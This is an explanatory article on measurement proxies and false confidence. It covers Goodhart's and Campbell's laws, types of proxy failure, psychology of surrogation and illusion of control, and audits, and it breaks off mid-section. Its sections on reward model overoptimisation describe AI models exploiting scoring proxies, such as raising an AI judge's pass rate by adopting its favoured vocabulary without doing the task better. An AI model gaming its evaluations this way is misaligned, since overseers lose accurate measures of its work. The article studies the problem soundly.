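# Measurement proxies and false confidence in risk control and evaluation

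## What does it mean for a measure to give false confidence?

A measurement proxy is a quantity that people measure because they cannot directly measure the thing they care about. A bank cannot observe next year's losses, so it estimates them. A chemical company cannot observe how close a plant is to an explosion, so it counts injuries. An AI developer cannot watch everything its model will do for users, so it scores the model on test tasks. Such figures are useful, but they can look good when the organisation has poor control of the danger. A measure gives false confidence when a good figure leads people to believe wrongly that the danger is under control, and they act on that belief.

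Economists, psychologists and anthropologists independently identified parts of this problem from the late 1960s onwards. The best-known result is Goodhart's law, roughly that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The law explains a good deal about why measures fail, but less about why people believe them.

### Targets, proxies and control

The *target* is what an organisation cares about, such as few deaths, a solvent bank or a safe model. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that stands in for it. Managers often call the number itself a "target", as in a sales target, but by these definitions a sales target is a proxy that staff have been told to reach.

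*Control* is the ability to keep a harm within stated bounds. A report that the harm is within those bounds today can be correct even if no one has that ability. For example, a thermometer in a house with no heating can correctly read 20 degrees on a mild afternoon, but whether the owner controls the temperature depends on what she could do on a cold night.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property that people say it measures. The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell discussed an example in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). An experiment in New Jersey gave poor families a guaranteed income and found that the employed among them did not work less. Critics pointed out that the families knew the payments would stop after exactly three years. A prudent person would keep a job under those terms, but might not if the payments were permanent.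 So even if the data were sound, the experiment may have measured the response to a temporary payment, while the public argument was about a permanent one.

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard people, or a training process, push to improve a measured score. *Goodhart's Law*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish. Researchers may respond by splitting one paper into three, or by publishing seriously flawed work in journals that will accept it. The count then rises even though no more research has been done. If the university had recorded the count but not used it, researchers would have had no reason to do this.

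### Three questions about one number

Suppose a warehouse has forty fire doors to keep flames and smoke from spreading between bays. An inspector checks every door each month, and the log on the manager's wall lists all forty as inspected. Between visits, the forklift drivers prop the doors open with pallets because stopping to open them takes time.

The number is accurate because the inspector went to each door, tested its hinges, seals and closing mechanism, and signed the sheet. An auditor who compared the log with the inspector's movements would find no errors. The number would be inaccurate if the inspector had signed the sheet without testing the doors.

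*Does it track the target?* The manager wants any fire to stay in one bay. A door in perfect order can't contain a fire while a pallet holds it open. The log accurately shows forty out of forty doors in working order, but it would show the same whether the drivers had propped open every door or none.

Even an accurate measure doesn't reduce a risk unless someone has the means to act on it. Suppose the manager stops using the log and instead walks the floor at random hours, counting open doors. She finds thirty, which is accurate and much closer to what she cares about. But if the drivers work for a contractor that pays them by the pallet, and she has no say over the contractor, she knows about the danger but cannot reduce it.

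A reassuring answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to all of them. An audit checks only whether the figures are accurate, so spending more on audits would not help this warehouse. Each problem also needs a different remedy. False entries require better record-keeping, and a true but irrelevant figure requires a different measure. A manager who cannot act needs authority over the drivers, or money for magnetic catches that release the doors when the alarm sounds.

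### Four conditions for false confidence

False confidence exists when all of the following hold:

1. There is a number.
2. People infer from it that they have a danger under control.
3. The inference exceeds the control that exists.
4. Decisions depend on the inference.

The warehouse's result is forty out of forty, so the manager concludes that a fire would stay in one bay, but it would actually spread through the open doors. Because she believes a fire would be contained, she accepts a consignment of lithium batteries and puts off buying new sprinklers.

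If any one of these conditions is missing, the problem is different. A manager who has seen the pallets and ignores the log has a useless measure, but she has not been misled. If she believes the log but nothing depends on that belief, her mistake does no harm. If she trusts the foreman's word that the doors are fine, with no figure involved, she is complacent in the ordinary way. That may be just as dangerous, but better measurement might correct it, whereas the log is itself a measurement, and it reassured her.

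The hard part is usually establishing whether people infer more control from a measure than they actually have. The gap is a matter of degree, and there is little evidence of how well a control works until something tests it. The absence of fires in a warehouse, for example, does not show whether its fire doors work. Hindsight can cause the opposite error, making justified confidence look false. If a bank expects to lose more than a certain sum on one day in a hundred, a single such day does not show that its confidence was misplaced. Examining the control itself gives better evidence, for example by setting off the fire alarm on an ordinary working afternoon and counting the doors that close.

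### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The British economist Charles Goodhart arrived at his law after one of his own forecasts failed. He joined the Bank of England in 1968, and by 1970 he and the Bank's other economists had estimated what looked like a stable relation between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. If the relation was stable, the Bank could manage the growth of money through interest rates alone and give up its direct limits on bank lending. The Bank made this change in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, the reprint of his original conference paper, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy".

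Broad money, a total that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew in 1972 and 1973 far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The likely reason is that once the limits had gone, banks competed for large deposits by offering much better interest rates. At times the rates were so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The Bank had justified changing the rules by relying on the old relation, which described how banks behaved before the change.

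Other countries had similar trouble. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart (2018) recalled that many of these relations had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for whichever measure of money each country had chosen to guide policy. This was the basis for his remark, at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first to mention the law.

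Goodhart described the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and he was right about the limits. The evidence covered a few turbulent years that included an oil shock. Each country had also picked the measure with the best record so far, and anything picked for its record tends to do somewhat worse afterwards, even if nobody puts pressure on it. His later comments are more useful for understanding false confidence. Authorities that have set a numerical goal often want to show that they have met it, which gives them a reason to ignore distortions they ought to catch. They may go easy on people they can see manipulating the figure, and then claim a success.

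Campbell was concerned with social programmes. In the 1976 paper he proposed what he called "pessimistic laws", at least for the United States: the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. The claim about distortion goes further than Goodhart's remark, because Campbell predicted damage to the activity itself as well as to the indicator.

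Campbell's police example contains both. Some American jurisdictions judged their police by the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, or by waiting to record them until they had solved the case. They could also raise it through plea bargaining, in which a burglar caught in the act might get a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, because each confession cleared a case. The researcher who documented the practice believed that many of these men were confessing to burglaries they had not committed. If so, the statistic improved, the burglar went free sooner, and police stopped looking for the real culprits. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal", so his laws are better read as a warning about a tendency than as an estimate of how often it occurs.

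The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from Strathern (1997), not Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper, *'Improving ratings'*, is an anthropologist's study of the audits then spreading through British universities. She was following Hoskin (1996), who had written in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In both versions, the "target" is a score that people must reach, so it is a proxy under optimisation pressure.

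Strathern's wording made the claim stronger. Goodhart had said that a relation between two quantities *tends* to collapse under pressure, but Strathern dropped "tends" and said that the measure stops being a good one. One of her own examples supports a milder claim. The more people come to expect good examination results, the less those results distinguish one candidate from another. That can happen without cheating, and the examination may still show that the candidates know the subject.

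The printed versions of Campbell's and Goodhart's papers are both dated 1976, but Campbell had presented a version of his at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. If that version included the passage on indicators, it came fourteen months before Goodhart's presentation in Sydney. Campbell's *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) had already listed the way publishing a social indicator can change its later readings among the threats to a valid study. It also predicted that administrators who felt threatened by a measurement system would sabotage it, but it did not state a general law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) drops the "arguably" and says that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart second, each independently. The dates seem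 to support this. The 2018 paper also observes that writers use "Goodhart's law" for several distinct kinds of failure, which has perhaps made the term ambiguous.

### The measure and the belief

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure under pressure, while false confidence is about what people believe when they read the measure, and either can occur without the other.

Campbell described a case of overconfidence that involved no gaming. In 1955 Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. The next year there were 284 deaths. The governor announced that the programme had saved 40 lives, a fall of 12.3 per cent, and was "definitely worthwhile". Nobody had tampered with the count, and road deaths were exactly what the state cared about. But the fall in deaths was weak evidence that the crackdown had caused it.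 Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that the figures varied a lot in the surrounding years. The 1956 drop was the largest in the series, but only by a trivial margin. Governments also tend to launch crackdowns after unusually bad years, which are likely to be followed by better ones whatever the government does.

Campbell and Ross still concluded that the crackdown had done some good, partly because deaths did not rise again in any of the later years they examined. But the governor had credited it with the whole fall, and they could not say with any confidence how much of that fall was due to chance.

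A failed measure can also cause false alarm, as broad money did in Britain in the early 1980s. The Thatcher government based its plan against inflation on controlling the growth of broad money, although Goodhart and others at the Bank of England warned that the link between broad money and national income was too unreliable for the purpose. In the summer of 1980 the government removed a restriction on bank deposits, and broad money rose by nearly 5 per cent in a month, more than double the Bank's forecast. Officials worried for several years that the extra money would turn into extra spending, but it did not, and inflation fell at about the rate the government wanted. The link between broad money and national income had broken down, much as Goodhart's law predicts.

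Pressure on a measure is more dangerous when it makes results look better. The police officers in Campbell's example had strong reasons to raise the clearance rate, and without an independent record of complaints, an outsider who saw the rate rise had little way of finding out why.

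## How does a measure come apart from what it stands for?

The police officers inflated their clearance rate deliberately, but a proxy can also stop tracking its target when everyone is honest, and even when nobody reacts to the measurement. Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the mechanisms into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional and extremal failures require only that someone choose whatever scores highest. A causal failure happens when that person's actions change the relation between proxy and target. An adversarial failure happens when other people with their own aims respond to the measure.

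### Regressional failure and the best of 100

Almost every proxy contains some error, so choosing the highest scorer selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. An employer tests 100 candidates and hires the one with the highest score, where

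score = true quality + error

Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.5.
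3. Quality supplies half the variance in the scores, so on average it also supplies half of any particular score. The winner's expected quality is about 1.8.

No one has cheated, and the test isn't biased. Across all candidates the errors average zero. But the employer hires only the winner, whose error averages about 1.8, so the score overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives these averages:

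| Candidates tested | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Testing more people widens the gap between the winner's score and their actual quality, but that quality keeps rising too. The employer was right to use the test, since candidates chosen at random would have an average quality of 0. The mistake would be to treat the score of 3.5 as the new recruit's actual quality and assign work that requires that level.

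An employer who knew the variances of quality and error could correct their estimates of quality by halving every score, and *Embedded Agency* suggests that this makes regressional failure the easiest kind to beat. But the employer can't tell from the scores alone how much of their variance is error, and halving them doesn't change the ranking. The ranking is also least informative at the top. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.3 among those who score above 3.5.

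### Extremal, causal and adversarial failure

Halving the scores works because the relation between score and quality is the same for everyone. In an extremal failure, selecting for high scores leads to conditions where the usual relation no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than its makers designed it for. An insurer who had matched the gauge's readings to the damage from ordinary gales would underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

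Even when the gauge is accurate, the insurer's formula can be too simple, because a curve may look like a straight line over the observed range. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because ordinary data can show how noisy a measure usually is but may contain no sign of a sharp change at more extreme values.

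A causal failure can occur even when the original relation was understood correctly. Suppose a regulator uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If it builds enough of them in one area, they slow the wind, and the model is no longer accurate there. The Bank of England's trouble after 1971 was arguably also a causal failure, because the Bank removed the lending limits under which its relation between money and incomes had held.

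The usual example of adversarial failure is a story from colonial India, whose historical accuracy Manheim and Garrabrant treat with some caution. British officials who wanted fewer cobras offered a reward for dead ones. People bred cobras and killed them for the reward, and the country supposedly ended up with more cobras than before. The officials had created the incentive, but in other cases people already have reasons to influence a decision, and they arrange to score well once they learn which measure will determine it.

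### Measuring the effect of optimisation pressure

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study done at the AI company OpenAI, measured how a target responds as pressure on its proxy gradually increases, which none of the examples above shows. The study looked at reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model's score for a new answer predicts how much people would like it, so the score is a proxy for what people want. Developers then adjust a language model so that its answers score higher.

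Tracing the whole curve would have taken a very large number of human judgements, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a model in place of the humans:

1. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward.
2. They had this gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for checking.
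3. They trained smaller reward models on the remaining labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. These were the proxies.
4. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold score as they went.

They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, much as the employer did with 100 candidates. In reinforcement learning, repeated training changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

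To put pressure on a scale, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original language model. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows slowly: about 3.6 for 100 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold reward:

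- best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

R is the gain in gold reward over the original model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gain grows and β how fast further optimisation reduces it. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

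Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then gave it a fair test by extending the experiment to 60,000, where it still fitted. They had less confidence in the reinforcement-learning formula near zero KL divergence, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The two methods also increase KL divergence at very different rates, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation.

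Larger proxies were more reliable, with β falling smoothly as their size grew. More training data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This surprised the researchers, who had thought a larger model might exploit the proxy sooner.

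If the proxy were just the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed error, more selection would always increase the gold reward, just as it brought the employer better recruits in the best-of-100 calculation. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal failure. For example, a proxy trained on ordinary answers might favour longer ones because they tend to be better, and optimisation might then produce answers so long that this is no longer true. They did not expect adversarial failure from models of that ability, and warned that their curves might break down once models could manipulate a proxy deliberately.

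The experiment's main weakness is that its "true" reward was itself a model's output. It shows how a small model's scores diverge from a larger model's, but not how far the larger model's scores had already diverged from what people want. Both models were also built on the same GPT-3 design, so they may have shared some errors. Any shared error would have counted as true quality, making the proxies look better than they were.

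### What later experiments confirmed and changed

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found the same rise and fall in models other than GPT-3, across different training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the pattern, but each round helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues had similarly calculated from their own curve that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen.

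Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, to find out how much the peak improves with more data. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold reward each proxy could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the peak gain by only about 40 per cent.

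For Aouad and colleagues' smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so it is safer to conclude that returns diminish steeply than that the exact formula is right. They also derived the square-root law from a model much like the employer's problem, in which someone uses noisy comparisons to choose among normally distributed options. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences, or by training a language model instead of selecting from its answers.

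Other work has weakened the idea that every imperfect proxy must make true reward rise and then fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-*n* to an auction, where the winning bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They proved that, under certain assumptions, true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, so it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Their abstract calls the rise and fall "inevitable", which is stronger than the theorem supports.

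A proxy can give every answer the wrong score and do no harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that adding the same constant to every true score makes all the scores wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so selecting by that proxy would still choose the right answers.

Choosing a proxy for its accuracy is less safe than it sounds. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this link in creative writing, using AI judges that state in words which of two stories is better. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered at once. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of stories.

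When Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train story-writing models, the order usually reversed. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with a quick judge reached a higher peak gold rating than the one trained with a reasoning judge, though chance could explain some of the gaps. One reasoning judge also trained a better writer when it was 79.2 per cent accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3 per cent. The quick and reasoning judges were trained by different methods, so the reversal may have little to do with reasoning itself.

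The experiment also complicates the earlier finding about model size. With reasoning judges, an 8-billion-parameter writer peaked at around step 130 of training and a 4-billion-parameter one at around step 320, while smaller writers peaked near the end, at roughly step 460. Gao and colleagues measured distance rather than training steps, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they make it harder to assume that a proxy is as reliable for a larger model as for a smaller one.

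The gold model was again a weak point. Raychev and colleagues had trained it to predict votes on stories posted to Reddit, and it matched 79 per cent of the votes it had not seen. A different AI judge compared a sample of the results and preferred the quick judges' writers in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to be conclusive. One writer, at its peak gold rating, began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line, a repetition that a human reader would probably have noticed.

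The same problem can arise without any training. Wahi reports that changing a model's written instructions raised its pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The model had adopted the vocabulary the judge favoured, but its precision in identifying defects had not changed. This is a single case from Wahi's own earlier work, though it is unusually clear because performance on the task was also measured separately.

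### Can the four kinds predict a failure?

An obvious objection to Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure is that they are labels for a proxy that has already failed, whereas an organisation needs to know beforehand whether its proxy will fail and under how much pressure. The kind of failure also depends on whether the person altering the measure is the one relying on it. When a teacher alters grades, the failure is causal if the teacher relies on them to track learning, and adversarial if the teacher alters them because a school authority relies on them, even though the altered grades look the same.

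Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) accept much of this in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models. They call the four kinds "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", and ask for evidence of the particular mechanism before anyone applies a label, not just a score that rises while quality falls. Manheim and Garrabrant presented their paper as an attempt to categorise failures, so the objection applies mainly to people who use it as a forecasting tool. The categories are still useful for deciding what to check: the size of the error, the range of past data, the effect of one's own actions, and the interests of the people who can move the score.

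Researchers have also studied mathematically how often a proxy makes very large errors. Extreme values are very rare in a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, but in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of personal fortunes, a few values are far larger than the rest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that normally distributed error causes only a weak version of the problem. If the error has a heavy enough tail, heavier than the target's, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers.

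Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached a related result for reinforcement learning. Loosening the limit on how far a model may move from its starting point lets true quality grow without bound if the error in the reward is light-tailed, but if the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an enormous reward without improving. They found errors consistent with light tails in existing reward models.

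This reassuring result is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which true reward fell. One possible explanation is that the proofs assume error is independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that when quality and error are both normally distributed and quality varies more than error, quality still rises with the score, even if quality and error are correlated. They call this case "benign", although the score becomes less and less informative about which of the top options is best.

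They then constructed a case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality. As the score rises, expected quality falls towards zero. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what the earlier work had found for independent errors. The example is artificial, but it shows that expected quality at high scores depends on how error and quality are related, as well as on the tail of the error.

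Predictions about when a proxy will fail also depend on how strong the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows theoretically that a sufficiently capable system will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the target. A sufficiently constrained system can use the same proxy to do better than it would with no information. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a bound on how far the proxy and true reward diverge to calculate a safe point at which to stop optimising, though stopping there may sacrifice some true reward. Wahi adds that a model's distance from its starting point is not a reliable guide on its own, because a serious scoring flaw may lie close to the model's ordinary behaviour.

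Someone can use these results to predict when a proxy will fail only if they already know a good deal about its errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that in practice people can observe neither the goal nor the error directly. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they had the gold reward at every step. A developer with only the proxy score would have seen it rise both before and after the peak.

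## Why do people go on trusting the number?

Some people misplace their trust in a number only because they lack information, like a developer who sees only the proxy score. But people also trust figures they know to be imperfect, and sometimes they explain away a bad reading to keep a good one. Psychologists and accounting researchers have looked for the cause in how individuals think, while historians and organisational researchers have asked what institutions use numbers for.

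### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The idea behind surrogation comes from the accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) quotes his 1975 remark that figures "have no utility in themselves apart from their function to represent" other things. Ijiri called anything that carries information about something else a "surrogate", and he thought people might come to see the measurement as the end rather than a means.

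Suppose a firm wants satisfied customers and surveys them every quarter. Its managers surrogate if they start to treat the survey score as though it were customer satisfaction. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) predicted that managers would do this more when their pay depended on a single measure of a goal than when it depended on several measures of the same goal. Two experiments supported the prediction.

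One explanation is that people often answer a hard question by answering an easier one without noticing the switch. Asked "Are our customers happy?", they may instead answer "Has the score gone up?" If three scores disagree, it is harder to mistake any one of them for the answer.

The participants' preference for the measure is hard to explain by money alone. They continued to favour it when the researchers removed the payment, and even when doing so cost them money.

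Akinyele tested a related prediction online with 80 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read a short business case and made decisions as managers of the company in it. Some received fixed pay and others received performance pay, and the case described a company culture that valued either control or flexibility. Performance pay increased surrogation, but culture made no detectable difference. Each combination of pay and culture had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of culture.

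*Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers treat the measure as the goal. It also found support for the theory that keeping the two apart takes more effort than confusing them. If so, a dashboard could mislead even managers whose pay doesn't depend on its readings.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. There seems to be no published direct replication of the 2012 experiments, and Akinyele compared performance pay with fixed pay, not one measure with several. *Replication in experimental management accounting research* (2021), an editorial, says that small samples and flexible methods of collecting data cast doubt on early experiments in the field. The Mechanical Turk workers were also playing managers at a company they had just read about. Someone who has run a chemical plant for ten years might be harder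 to fool, or more attached to a familiar figure.

Another problem is that Choi and colleagues define surrogation as acting "as though the measures were the construct of interest", and a person can act that way without believing it. In one of Akinyele's examples, lecturers who know that student evaluations will determine how the university rates their teaching may give higher grades near the end of the semester. Akinyele says that they have surrogated the evaluations for good teaching. But they may know that their teaching hasn't improved, in which case only the dean who reads the evaluations has a false belief.

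An experiment by the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley suggests that people who game a measure can come to believe in it. In his account, tying pay to a measure leads people to distort their decisions, and they then adjust their beliefs to fit those decisions, perhaps because acting against one's own judgement is uncomfortable. Strategic Finance's *let me explain!* describes his finding that people who could explain their choices in writing distorted them less and were less likely to mistake the measure for reality. The lecturers might therefore start by gaming their evaluations and end up sincerely believing that they teach better.

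### The illusion of control

A manager can understand exactly what a measure stands for and still overestimate her influence over it. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as expecting a higher chance of personal success than the odds justify. She proposed that people become overconfident in games of chance when the games share features with games of skill: competition, choice, familiarity and involvement.

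*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's best-known experiment. Office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets with pictures of football players, and 27 workers chose their tickets while 26 took whatever the experimenter gave them. Shortly before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their tickets asked for $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96.

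In another of her experiments, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to swap their tickets for ones in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 per cent refused, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

Neither result shows directly that people thought they were more likely to win. A worker might ask for more money because he likes the player on his ticket, or because he would hate to sell a ticket he had picked and then watch it win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control*, raised both possibilities and ran 17 preregistered experiments, with 10,825 participants in all, to isolate the effect of choice. (Preregistered means that they published their plans before collecting the data.)

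In the first nine experiments, people who chose their own lottery numbers or chocolates were no more confident of a good outcome than people who received them at random. Klusowski and co-authors then tested whether their method could detect an effect. When all six numbers in a lottery had the same chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet an average of 18 cents out of 50. When the chances differed, so that choosing did help, choosers bet an average of 25 cents and non-choosers 20.

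A small effect finally appeared when a prize was hidden in one of several identical boxes. With three boxes, choosers gave their own box a 35.6 per cent chance on average, and non-choosers gave theirs 32.1 per cent. But this difference could arise even if choosing changed no one's beliefs. Suppose a few people already suspect that the middle box is lucky. They will take it if they can choose, but they will usually get a different box if the computer decides. The choosers will then be more confident in their boxes on average.

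To test this, Klusowski and colleagues also asked some people for their estimates before anyone had a box. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) summarises the last of these experiments and reports a new, larger version with 3,064 participants. The table shows how many people thought the boxes had unequal chances, although they had been told the chances were equal.

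| When people gave their estimates | Klusowski and colleagues | Monson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone had a box | 24% | 20.7% |
| After choosing a box | 19% | 22.0% |
| After receiving a box at random | 36% | 22.2% |

If choice caused the illusion, the middle row should be the highest, but it isn't in either experiment. Monson and colleagues found that superstition was a much better predictor. People who agreed with statements such as "horoscopes are right too often for it to be a coincidence" were more likely to give unequal odds.

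Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, and note that researchers in Quebec had struggled to reproduce Langer's effects decades earlier. But they think the newer work challenges a narrow version of her theory. People who play their children's birthdays in a lottery already feel that those numbers are special, and choosing lets them act on that feeling.

Another of Langer's findings has held up better, and it is closer to the situation of a manager reading monthly figures. In *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, Langer and Roth (1975) asked people to predict coin tosses and controlled when their predictions would succeed. Early successes made people think they were better at predicting. Eben and colleagues (2023) reproduced this online in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, though the effect was smaller than they had expected. In a companion experiment, early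 wins again raised people's estimates of their ability, but the overall results were mixed.

A new plant manager whose first six months happen to be free of accidents might make the same mistake. This is an extrapolation from a fair coin, which nobody can influence, to plant safety, which a manager can partly influence. She would be overestimating an influence she does have. Clark and Wohl make the same point about poker players and stock traders, who overestimate their skill but do have some.

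An experiment suggests why people might not want to examine their sense of control too closely. Breathing air enriched with carbon dioxide can bring on severe anxiety in people with panic disorder. Patients panicked less when they had a dial they believed would reduce the gas, although the dial did nothing.

### Why institutions turn to numbers

These experiments study one person at a time, but many people handle a safety report or a bank's risk figure, and people outside the organisation often demand it. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that institutions adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. An official who faces suspicious rivals needs a method that seems to leave no room for favouritism, whereas one whose judgement everyone respects can simply give an opinion.

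Porter's main American example was the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. From the 1930s, the law required the benefits of its flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Railways, electricity companies and competing government agencies challenged the Corps's calculations, and these disputes led to more uniform rules for cost–benefit analysis. French state engineers had comparable mathematical skills but more prestige, and they kept more freedom to use their own judgement.

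These historical cases are good evidence that distrust can drive the adoption of numbers, but they can't show how often it does so compared with other causes, such as cheaper data. Numbers adopted out of distrust aren't necessarily bad. A public rule can stop an official from favouring his friends even if it measures benefits crudely. But the qualities that make a figure easy to defend, such as uniformity and a clear procedure, are different from accuracy, and outsiders can check them much more easily than accuracy.

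Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997) about the same spread of audits that Strathern studied in universities. Auditors can rarely inspect everything an organisation does, so they increasingly examine its systems for checking itself. A hospital's auditors, for example, might confirm that it has a procedure for reviewing surgical errors but never observe any surgery. Power said such audits produce comfort, meaning that people who read them feel able to stop worrying.

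Power also noticed that failure does little to discredit auditing. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, critics tend to conclude that the auditors were careless, and they ask for more auditing. They may be right in a particular case, but if people blame every failure on poor execution, they will never conclude that the method itself can't detect the problem. Power's book is mostly argument, illustrated with examples from finance, medicine and other fields. It doesn't measure how much comfort readers take from audits, or whether they take too much.

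### Checks that change nobody's mind

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, the safety researchers Rae and Alexander (2017) call an activity probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. To identify cases, they look for a specific check meant to be informative that didn't change decision-makers' beliefs. They used official reports and other documents to study three accidents and a fatal government programme.

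One of the cases concerned the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. In 2006 the battery's manufacturer drove a steel nail through a single cell to cause a short circuit. It concluded from that one documented test that a short circuit wouldn't spread to other cells or start a fire. The conclusion influenced a risk assessment that put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed in January 2013, within the first 52,000 flight hours. If the assessment had been right, the chance of one such failure in that time would have been less than about one in 190,000.

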